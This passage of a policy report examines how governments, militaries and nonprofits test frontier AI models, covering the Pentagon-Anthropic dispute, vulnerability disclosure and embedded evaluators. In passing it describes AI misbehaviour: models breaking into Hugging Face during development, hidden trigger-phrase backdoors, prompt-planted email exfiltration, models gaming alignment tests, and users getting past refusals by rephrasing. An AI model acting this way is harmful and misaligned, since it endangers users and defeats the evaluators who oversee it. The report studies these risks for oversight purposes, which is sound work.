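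The charter doesn't mention AI models. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The 2025 agent flaws fit that definition because they let an attacker take over a user's session. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus fits it poorly, because it puts nobody's computer or data at risk. The charter also excludes some misuse of a product's available features, and a jailbreak uses the same text box as every customer.

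Two other exceptions probably keep many AI findings out. Agencies need not submit flaws they find through security research and intend to disclose promptly, such as those CAISI reported to OpenAI. Agreements with private companies can also restrict what the government does with a flaw.

The gap matters most when an intelligence agency tests a model without its developer's cooperation. Suppose the NSA discovers a hidden instruction that makes a popular AI assistant forward its user's email. The agency might want to use it on foreign officials who rely on the assistant. Since the attack threatens the confidentiality of information, the NSA should submit it to the board. If the agency instead discovers a jailbreak for weapons advice, the charter apparently doesn't require anyone to consider telling the developer. The agency would have less reason to keep the jailbreak secret, though, because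 it would be hard to use for spying.

Britain's GCHQ has a similar process, which it described publicly in 2018. The starting position is that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and agency staff have to make the case for keeping it secret.

### What the clearinghouse is meant to do

AI models can now find software flaws quickly, so the maker of a widely used program may receive more reports than it can handle. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. According to the Federal Register text, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, such as power companies, take part voluntarily.

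The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning of software for flaws, find flaws and confirm that they are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. Suppose three companies use their models to scan the same banking program and produce 600 reports, of which 400 are duplicates and 150 are mistakes. A good clearinghouse would send the program's maker the 50 real flaws, with the most dangerous first.

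The order refers to "software vulnerabilities," so the clearinghouse may not handle jailbreaks or a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The clearinghouse is mainly meant for using AI to repair other software, and it can't replace CAISI's public reports on the models themselves.

The order also doesn't explain how the clearinghouse relates to the vulnerabilities equities process, though the NSA has a role in both. A company might hesitate to report an unpatched flaw if it thought the agency could use the flaw before a patch was ready. A published rule that flaws reported by companies go only to the people who can fix them would remove that worry, but the agency would gather less intelligence.

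### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." But the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use.

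The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Delay is therefore risky even if nobody can break the encryption today. If a spy recorded a company's messages in October and learns to decrypt them in 2028, an upgrade in 2027 won't protect them.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the agencies they told, and they are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact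 dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned the public.

The vulnerabilities equities process binds agencies, so it couldn't have stopped the two companies from publishing. They seem to have accepted the delay voluntarily, and they had good reason to. OpenAI could fix its agent in a day because it controlled the only copy that mattered. But the mathematics can't be patched, so each of the thousands of organizations that rely on it has to replace its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. If well-funded AI companies need months, many hospitals and local governments will need years, during which attackers could use a published method.

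The partial warning also did harm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies had to explain that the weaknesses were unrelated to papers Anthropic had recently published on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards.

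Organizations that made decisions during the silence may also have lost out. A hospital that signed a five-year contract in the autumn for a system with older encryption couldn't have known that the government had new reasons to advise against it. An earlier general warning would have helped the hospital without revealing a method, but it would also have alerted rival researchers that there was something to find. That is a real drawback when the discovery is the hard part.

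The discovery may not stay secret for long. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group elsewhere could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA both protects American encryption and breaks foreign encryption, so knowing about the weaknesses privately for months could have helped its codebreakers. There is no public evidence that the agency used them, and its urgent advice to switch would eventually make them useless against anyone who followed it.

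### Secrecy against correction

The case for secrecy is strongest for material that an attacker could use directly, such as a working jailbreak, an unpatched flaw or the method behind the encryption findings. There is also a good case for withholding private benchmark tasks. A percentage score might help a criminal decide which model to steal, but it contains no attack method, so CAISI could publish Mythos Preview's score in July without revealing how to break into a system.

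Confidentiality also encourages cooperation. Developers of American models volunteer for testing, and one that expects an embarrassing government report may offer less access or none. The 2025 work depended on internal tools and models without guardrails, which no company would give to a tester it distrusted. This is the best argument against publishing every result immediately, but it applies only to American models that developers supply. The argument is much weaker after a model's release, when customers already rely on the model.

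Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Because CAISI published its DeepSeek report, readers could catch its overstated comparison of Chinese propaganda, and critics could challenge its private benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 report's appendices described the benchmarks, setup and statistics, so a skeptic with enough computing power could try to reproduce the results. Nobody outside the government can do this with a classified test.

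Suppose a report contains an error that each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing. One internal reviewer will probably miss it. If five outside teams read the report independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Real teams tend to miss some of the same errors, so the true advantage is smaller. But some outsiders, such as the developer's competitors and critics, have a motive to find mistakes, which an agency's own staff seldom have.

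An intelligence agency can publish some of its work on AI without giving away secrets. In June 2026, the same month as the American halt, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, co-published a case study on testing frontier models in government cyber defense. The subject made the study easier to publish, because lessons about defending a network are useful to other defenders. The study doesn't show that GCHQ would publish a scored evaluation of what a model could do for an attacker.

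The US government could separate its findings in a similar way. CAISI could give a developer the full details immediately, let it fix what it can, and publish the scores, model version and test conditions some weeks after release, while keeping the prompts and tasks private. It could reasonably start with GPT-5.6. OpenAI has sold that model to the public since July 9, so a report would no longer expose an unreleased product, and customers could compare the government's results with their own experience.

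## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the conflicts of interest it shows

A government evaluation is easier to trust when the officials responsible for it have nothing to gain from the result. In 2026 the Pentagon was testing Anthropic's models, buying them, and trying to punish the company over its contract terms. Anthropic's lawsuits made many of the officials' emails and memos public, so outsiders can see the conflicts of interest more clearly than in the other cases.

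### From the 2025 contracts to the blacklist

In the summer of 2025, the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and a Pentagon security agency had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In early 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

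Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave ordinary customers. It allowed the Pentagon to use its models to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

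Hegseth met with Anthropic on February 24 and said that if it did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4.

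### Each side's reasons

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, he said Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

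The Pentagon argued that the military should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Officials told Axios that arguing with a company over individual uses was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Officers facing an incoming missile might not have time for that call. The Pentagon also claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this claim.

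In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical model. Thayer also filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon. The concern is reasonable, since commanders need to know whether a tool will work before they plan around it. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it had no technical means to enforce its limits or to shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

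OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted lawful uses but kept limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions made without a human, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The company says it can enforce these limits because it controls its safety systems and runs its models in the cloud. If so, it kept more technical control than Anthropic had, and technical risk alone can't explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently. The Pentagon may have cared more about getting a developer to accept the principle of lawful use than about technical risk.

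On August 31, the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil for unclassified work. It did not say whether OpenAI's limits apply there.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
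| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Could officials reasonably fear sabotage? | No | Yes |

Judge Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but MeriTalk reported that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. In June, between the first court orders and the final rulings, the Pentagon told the appeals court that it had reconsidered the designation and kept it, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

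An appeals court ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. He also took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

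On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argues the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not ruled on the request.

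### The negotiator who wrote the risk assessment

Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess a supplier's risk before a designation under section 3252. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but Lin found that nobody had changed the rule. Michael finished his four-page memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

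In the memo, Michael wrote that the risk rose as the negotiations went on, partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext.

The Pentagon had better evidence from the tests that it and its cloud providers run on each new Claude model before approving it for use. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this testing. Yet the officials who justified the designation did not discuss the tests or explain why they were insufficient.

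A developer could train a model to behave normally until it reads a certain phrase, and thousands of ordinary test prompts would probably miss the trigger. This danger could have supported a good argument, but the government focused on it in court only after first claiming that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Any developer of a closed model could plant such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other closed models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether it trusted the company.

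This is the strongest public evidence that a conflict of interest affected a government judgment about a developer. But the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in the parallel case, and Michael's memo assessed a supplier rather than testing a model. No public evidence shows that anyone changed any of Claude's test scores.

The power to punish developers could also distort what they tell evaluators. For example, a company that finds its model misidentifies 3 of 100 targets in a simulation might keep quiet instead of asking for a limit on the model's use, because it saw what happened to Anthropic. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about such risks. No developer is publicly known to have hidden a result for this reason.

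### A buyer that wants the product

A buyer eager to start using a model has a reason to overlook its faults. When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in and use it immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). If a Pentagon tester had then found that one summary in 20 contained an invented fact, the tester would have been reporting to a department whose leader had already told everyone to use the product.

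DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described the CDAO's response to questions about whether it had vetted the four companies' models before signing the 2025 agreements. An official replied that the department would assess risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices," then declined to say more. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these deals. She also noted that Grok had recently praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its instructions.

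An agreement to experiment with a model doesn't approve it for combat, and testing during a pilot can be sensible. The Pentagon may have tested the models thoroughly without saying so. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether it adopted any of them despite a bad score.

A buyer can also exaggerate a product's faults to get a lower price or better terms. Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic too risky to use or to compel it to supply Claude because the model was essential. Axios reported that someone involved saw the fight as a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other three companies. Together with Michael's email of March 4, this suggests the risk label was partly a bargaining tool. There is no similar evidence about price. All four agreements had the same maximum value, so test scores apparently did not affect it.

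### The NSA's use of Mythos

While the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic, the NSA, part of the same department, was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos under a special arrangement with the company. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using the model experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

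Lin found the government's interest in Mythos hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that an experiment is a good way to learn about a model it distrusts, and that losing an experimental tool does less harm than losing a tool during a battle. But testing military defenses can reveal their weaknesses, which makes it a strange task to give to a product from a company that might be a saboteur.

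Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute in June, which gives some support to the Pentagon's fear of being cut off. Those users probably relied on a service that Anthropic controlled, whereas it did not control the models installed on Pentagon systems. But the immediate cause of the loss was a government order, and Anthropic was not trying to influence a military operation.

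An agency that breaks into networks has reasons to keep some of the flaws it finds secret. If the NSA used Mythos to find a flaw in a router that both a Russian ministry and American hospitals use, reporting it would protect the hospitals but might end the agency's access to the ministry. The vulnerabilities equities process should force officials to weigh those interests, but its charter doesn't clearly cover a jailbreak of Mythos itself. If the NSA's hackers found a prompt that removed the model's refusals, they might want to keep it from Anthropic.

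The conflict of interest could also affect decisions about release. The NSA's director decides which models qualify for the government's voluntary early testing, which could give the agency's hackers up to a month's head start over the banks and power companies that get a model next. The agency might therefore benefit from a long review even if the model needed only a short one. However, an agency that relies on a model might want to avoid a finding that leads the government to restrict it again. NSPM-11 reduces this second problem by telling agencies to buy from several suppliers, so that losing one model matters less.

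There is no public evidence that the NSA has hidden a flaw in Mythos or changed a rating to keep an advantage, but this is only weak reassurance because the agency publishes so little.

### States that judge a rival's product

Taiwan, Estonia and the United States each benefit if their findings persuade customers to avoid Chinese chatbots. CAISI also has a commercial interest because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports.

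The public evidence shows distortion in how results were presented more than in how they were measured. NIST and the commerce secretary overstated parts of CAISI's 2025 results on DeepSeek, but nobody has shown that CAISI falsified a score, and some of its later findings favored Chinese developers. Readers can correct an exaggerated announcement by checking the detailed results, but a biased choice of tests is harder to correct because there are no results to check for tests that weren't run.

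### Scale AI, a contractor on both sides

Scale AI sells developers human-written examples and ratings for training models, and sells testing to the government. In February 2024, the CDAO hired it to develop tests of language models for military tasks. That November, Scale released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for national security work, so it was selling a model to the same kind of customer it was designing tests for.

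Meta's investment made the conflict larger. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The stake carries no votes, which limits Meta's control over Scale but not its financial interest. Several of Meta's competitors reduced their business with Scale after the deal, so they evidently took the conflict seriously.

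Scale could bias a test through the questions it writes, without changing any grades. If it wrote 300 questions and 60 closely resembled examples that Meta used in training, Llama's success rate on those 60 might rise from 70 to 90 percent. Llama would then get 12 more answers right, and its overall score would rise by four percentage points, which could be enough to move it past a better model. Scale could also learn from its tests where a competitor's model is weak, or recommend more training data of the kind it sells.

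No public evidence shows that Scale's Pentagon work favored Meta, and Meta was not among the four companies that won the 2025 agreements. Federal procurement rules generally don't let contractors evaluate their own or competitors' products without safeguards against bias. The Pentagon may have required separate teams or barred Scale from testing Meta's models, but it has not published enough about the work for outsiders to know.

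### Why government testers may still be careful

Government bodies have a clear advantage over many private evaluators, including some nonprofits, because they don't need a developer's money. The Pentagon also has a strong reason to find faults, because its own troops may suffer if a model fails. Its worry about models that stop working during an operation is self-interested, but it encourages rigorous testing.

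That incentive is weaker for the people who approve a model than for those who use it. An official may get credit for fast adoption this year and move to another job before the failures appear. The failures may also be hard to trace. Khlaaf warns that small errors in routine work can build up and reach intelligence reports or military decisions. If each of ten steps in producing a report has an independent 1 percent chance of introducing an error, the chance that the report is error-free is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. An analyst who finds a faulty report may not know which step or model caused the mistake.

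The Pentagon also doesn't suffer all the harm a model can cause. A model that wrongly flags an American as a suspect harms that person first, and a targeting error may kill foreign civilians. Anthropic's two limits concerned these kinds of harm. A military buyer has less reason to measure them than to measure the risk of a model refusing an order.

### What separate testing offices can fix

The Pentagon already has an office designed to reduce such conflicts. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after years of complaints that officials were judging their own weapons programs. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to Congress each year and reports directly to the defense secretary rather than through the officials who buy weapons. For major weapons programs, the law requires testing in realistic conditions before full production. It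 also generally bars contractors that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for judging it.

Similar rules for AI models would have kept Michael from assessing a company he was negotiating with, and Scale from designing tests for any model it had helped to build. But the strictest requirements apply to major programs, and agreements worth up to $200 million are probably too small to trigger them. The Pentagon or Congress would have to extend the rules to AI models.

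The office has also lost much of its staff. In May 2025, shortly before the AI agreements, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. Khlaaf sees the cut as a sign that the Pentagon wants faster adoption without the checks it has used since the 1980s. The timing fits her view, but there is no public evidence that Hegseth cut the office to help AI companies.

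The smaller office would struggle to keep up with AI models even if it had clear authority over them. A fighter jet stays in service for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. If four companies each supplied three new models a year, the office would have to test 12 models in addition to the weapons it already oversees. It could reuse many test tasks, but each new model could fail in new ways.

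Better access to the models would also help. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI center, told DefenseScoop that the government could do much more if it had the models' weights, and that it needs its own tests as well as the companies'. Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights. Testers who could inspect them in a secure building would have a better chance of finding a hidden trigger, though current methods can't guarantee it. This access would increase Anthropic's risk of theft, but it would give the Pentagon less reason to rely on its impression of the company's attitude.

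A separate office offers little protection against the defense secretary, who supervises its director and has already cut its staff. Michael's memo shows the same weakness in the existing rules. The Pentagon had assigned the risk assessment to an official outside the negotiations, but its leaders ignored that requirement, and Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling from Lin. Congress could set a minimum staff for the testing office and require it to send AI results, including classified ones, directly to the relevant committees. This would make bad results harder to hide, though officials could still ignore them.

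Such an office could have helped settle part of the dispute with Anthropic. Testers can study in simulations and on a firing range whether Claude can reliably control a weapon. If Claude failed, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limit on that use for its own safety. If it passed, Anthropic would have had to defend the limit on other grounds. A test could not have settled the disagreement over mass surveillance, because that was mainly about what the law should allow.

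## How nonprofit, academic and other civilian evaluators do this work

Civilian evaluators don't buy models for the military or break into foreign networks, so they avoid most of the conflicts of interest in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But those who test without the developer's help have little money and no special legal protection, and those who accept help let the developer decide how much they see and often how much they can publish.

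### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, a nongovernmental organization that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, published a self-funded pilot benchmark in July 2026. The organization graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 possible terrorist misuses of AI that the organization had listed.

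The testers wrote three versions of each request. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one claimed the user was a researcher. They asked each question once and graded the answer. They did not use jailbreaks or try again after a refusal.

About a third of the answers gave real assistance toward making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. To judge this, the testers ran equivalent web searches and compared each answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. This is a better measure than counting refusals, because repeating easily found information adds little danger. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases, and in another 15 percent they warned about the request but then answered it. Counting those warnings as refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 72 percent.

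The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful and 42 percent when it was research, with the requests otherwise unchanged. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on a claim that users can easily make up. CAISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern.

The headline figure of a third is rough. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving out those two would lower the figure to about 28 percent, if every model answered the same number of prompts and compliance is a fair guide to real assistance. The figure also depends on the mix of subjects. The models refused around 80 percent of the questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on operational security and planning, so a larger share of questions about explosives would have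 lowered the figure.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because a real user could rephrase a question and try again. They are lower bounds in that respect, but including the 126 kinds of misuse it hasn't tested could raise or lower the average.

Comparisons between single models are weaker still. Each model gave about 92 answers on average, so a rate of one third has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points in either direction. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, but the order could easily change in a second run. The results do suggest that an open-weight model can refuse well as long as nobody has altered it.

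### A trial that measured people

Grading a model's answers doesn't show whether people could use them. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, examined this directly in a randomized trial that UK AISI commissioned (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers gave 157 people hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Because they were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with similar skills.

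The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that ends in a complete attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

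That result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. Suppose 50 percent of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 32 percent of 40 without it. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points, so the data would fit either no effect or a very large one. If the chain is too hard for anyone to finish, completion rates can't show a difference between the groups.

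Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, although this difference was also not significant. The true gain in speed could be larger, because AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, and they would probably be slow. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started. If so, AI may do more to increase the number of would-be attackers than to improve the skilled ones.

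Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up questions to get past them. The trial therefore measured the help people get from a product with its safeguards on, whereas UK AISI and CAISI turned off the filters of closed American models when they compared hacking ability.

Trials with people are slow. When RAND published the results in May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already far better at hacking than the models in the trial. The method also suits assistants better than agents, because the user's skill matters less once a model can get through a small network by itself, as Kimi K3 did in one of ten attempts.

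### The Pentagon's test with clinicians

The CDAO has also used a civilian partner to test models the military might adopt. For its crowdsourced red-teaming program, it brought in Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes such tests, to examine chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that they found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

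Clinicians were a good choice, because a doctor will notice a missing allergy in a summary that a programmer would accept. But the count of 800 potential problems is hard to interpret because the Pentagon's announcement, as Fox reports it, doesn't include the total number of conversations. If the testers held 2,000, they found potential problems in up to 40 percent of them, and if they held 40,000, in no more than 2 percent. The announcement also doesn't identify the models, which of them did best, or how many of the potential problems turned out to be real. A civilian hospital could learn from it that chatbots make medical errors, but not which chatbot to avoid.

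The Pentagon said it would turn the findings into reusable test datasets. These may be more useful to it than the number of findings, because it could run the same questions on each new model before buying it. The arrangement also reduces the conflict created by the CDAO's job of speeding up adoption, since most of the people looking for faults were not involved in buying, although the office still controlled what the public learned.

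Humane Intelligence has described some of its other tests in more detail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with NIST in the fall of 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film guide reveal endings. The organizers then chose testers from the 30 best scorers to attack office software from four developers at a second event.

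Those developers had applied to take part, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could stay away. Kennedy and colleagues also don't name the US government partner behind the second event. An open call is a good way to find problems a company's own staff would miss, but the failure rate depends on who takes part and how hard they try, so it doesn't apply to ordinary users.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

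Apollo Research, a laboratory that began as a nonprofit and studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests shortly before release come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, when no outside customer could have tested them. An evaluator needs to be inside the company to catch such behavior.

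In the second half of 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access, which it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic has no veto, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

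These terms improved on an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under that older agreement for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust them on that.

METR published the first large report under the new access on November 5. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024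 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

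The missing evidence matters because the visible evidence is consistent with very different conclusions. METR's estimate from one benchmark index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of progress, depending on how it did the analysis. That could mean almost no change, or it could mean Anthropic is now making nearly three years of progress in one.

Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' business and science committee, asked about them, the company refused to give the committee the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Commercial secrecy here had much the same effect as classification has on the NSA's tests. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private,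 so Anthropic could have shared the material with the committee without publishing it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everyone agrees on what the books should contain, but AI evaluators have no such standard, so other researchers need to see the evidence to build one.

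There is some evidence that access has not made METR reluctant to publish findings that a company may not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

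Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes models' internal activity. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

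| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer may redact | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings, with no veto | Material in agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | No right to delay is publicly known |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask for one |
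| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for a delay |
| METR at OpenAI | An assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for one |

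Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor spends four months on a model and the report comes out two months later, many customers will have moved to a newer model before they can read the result.

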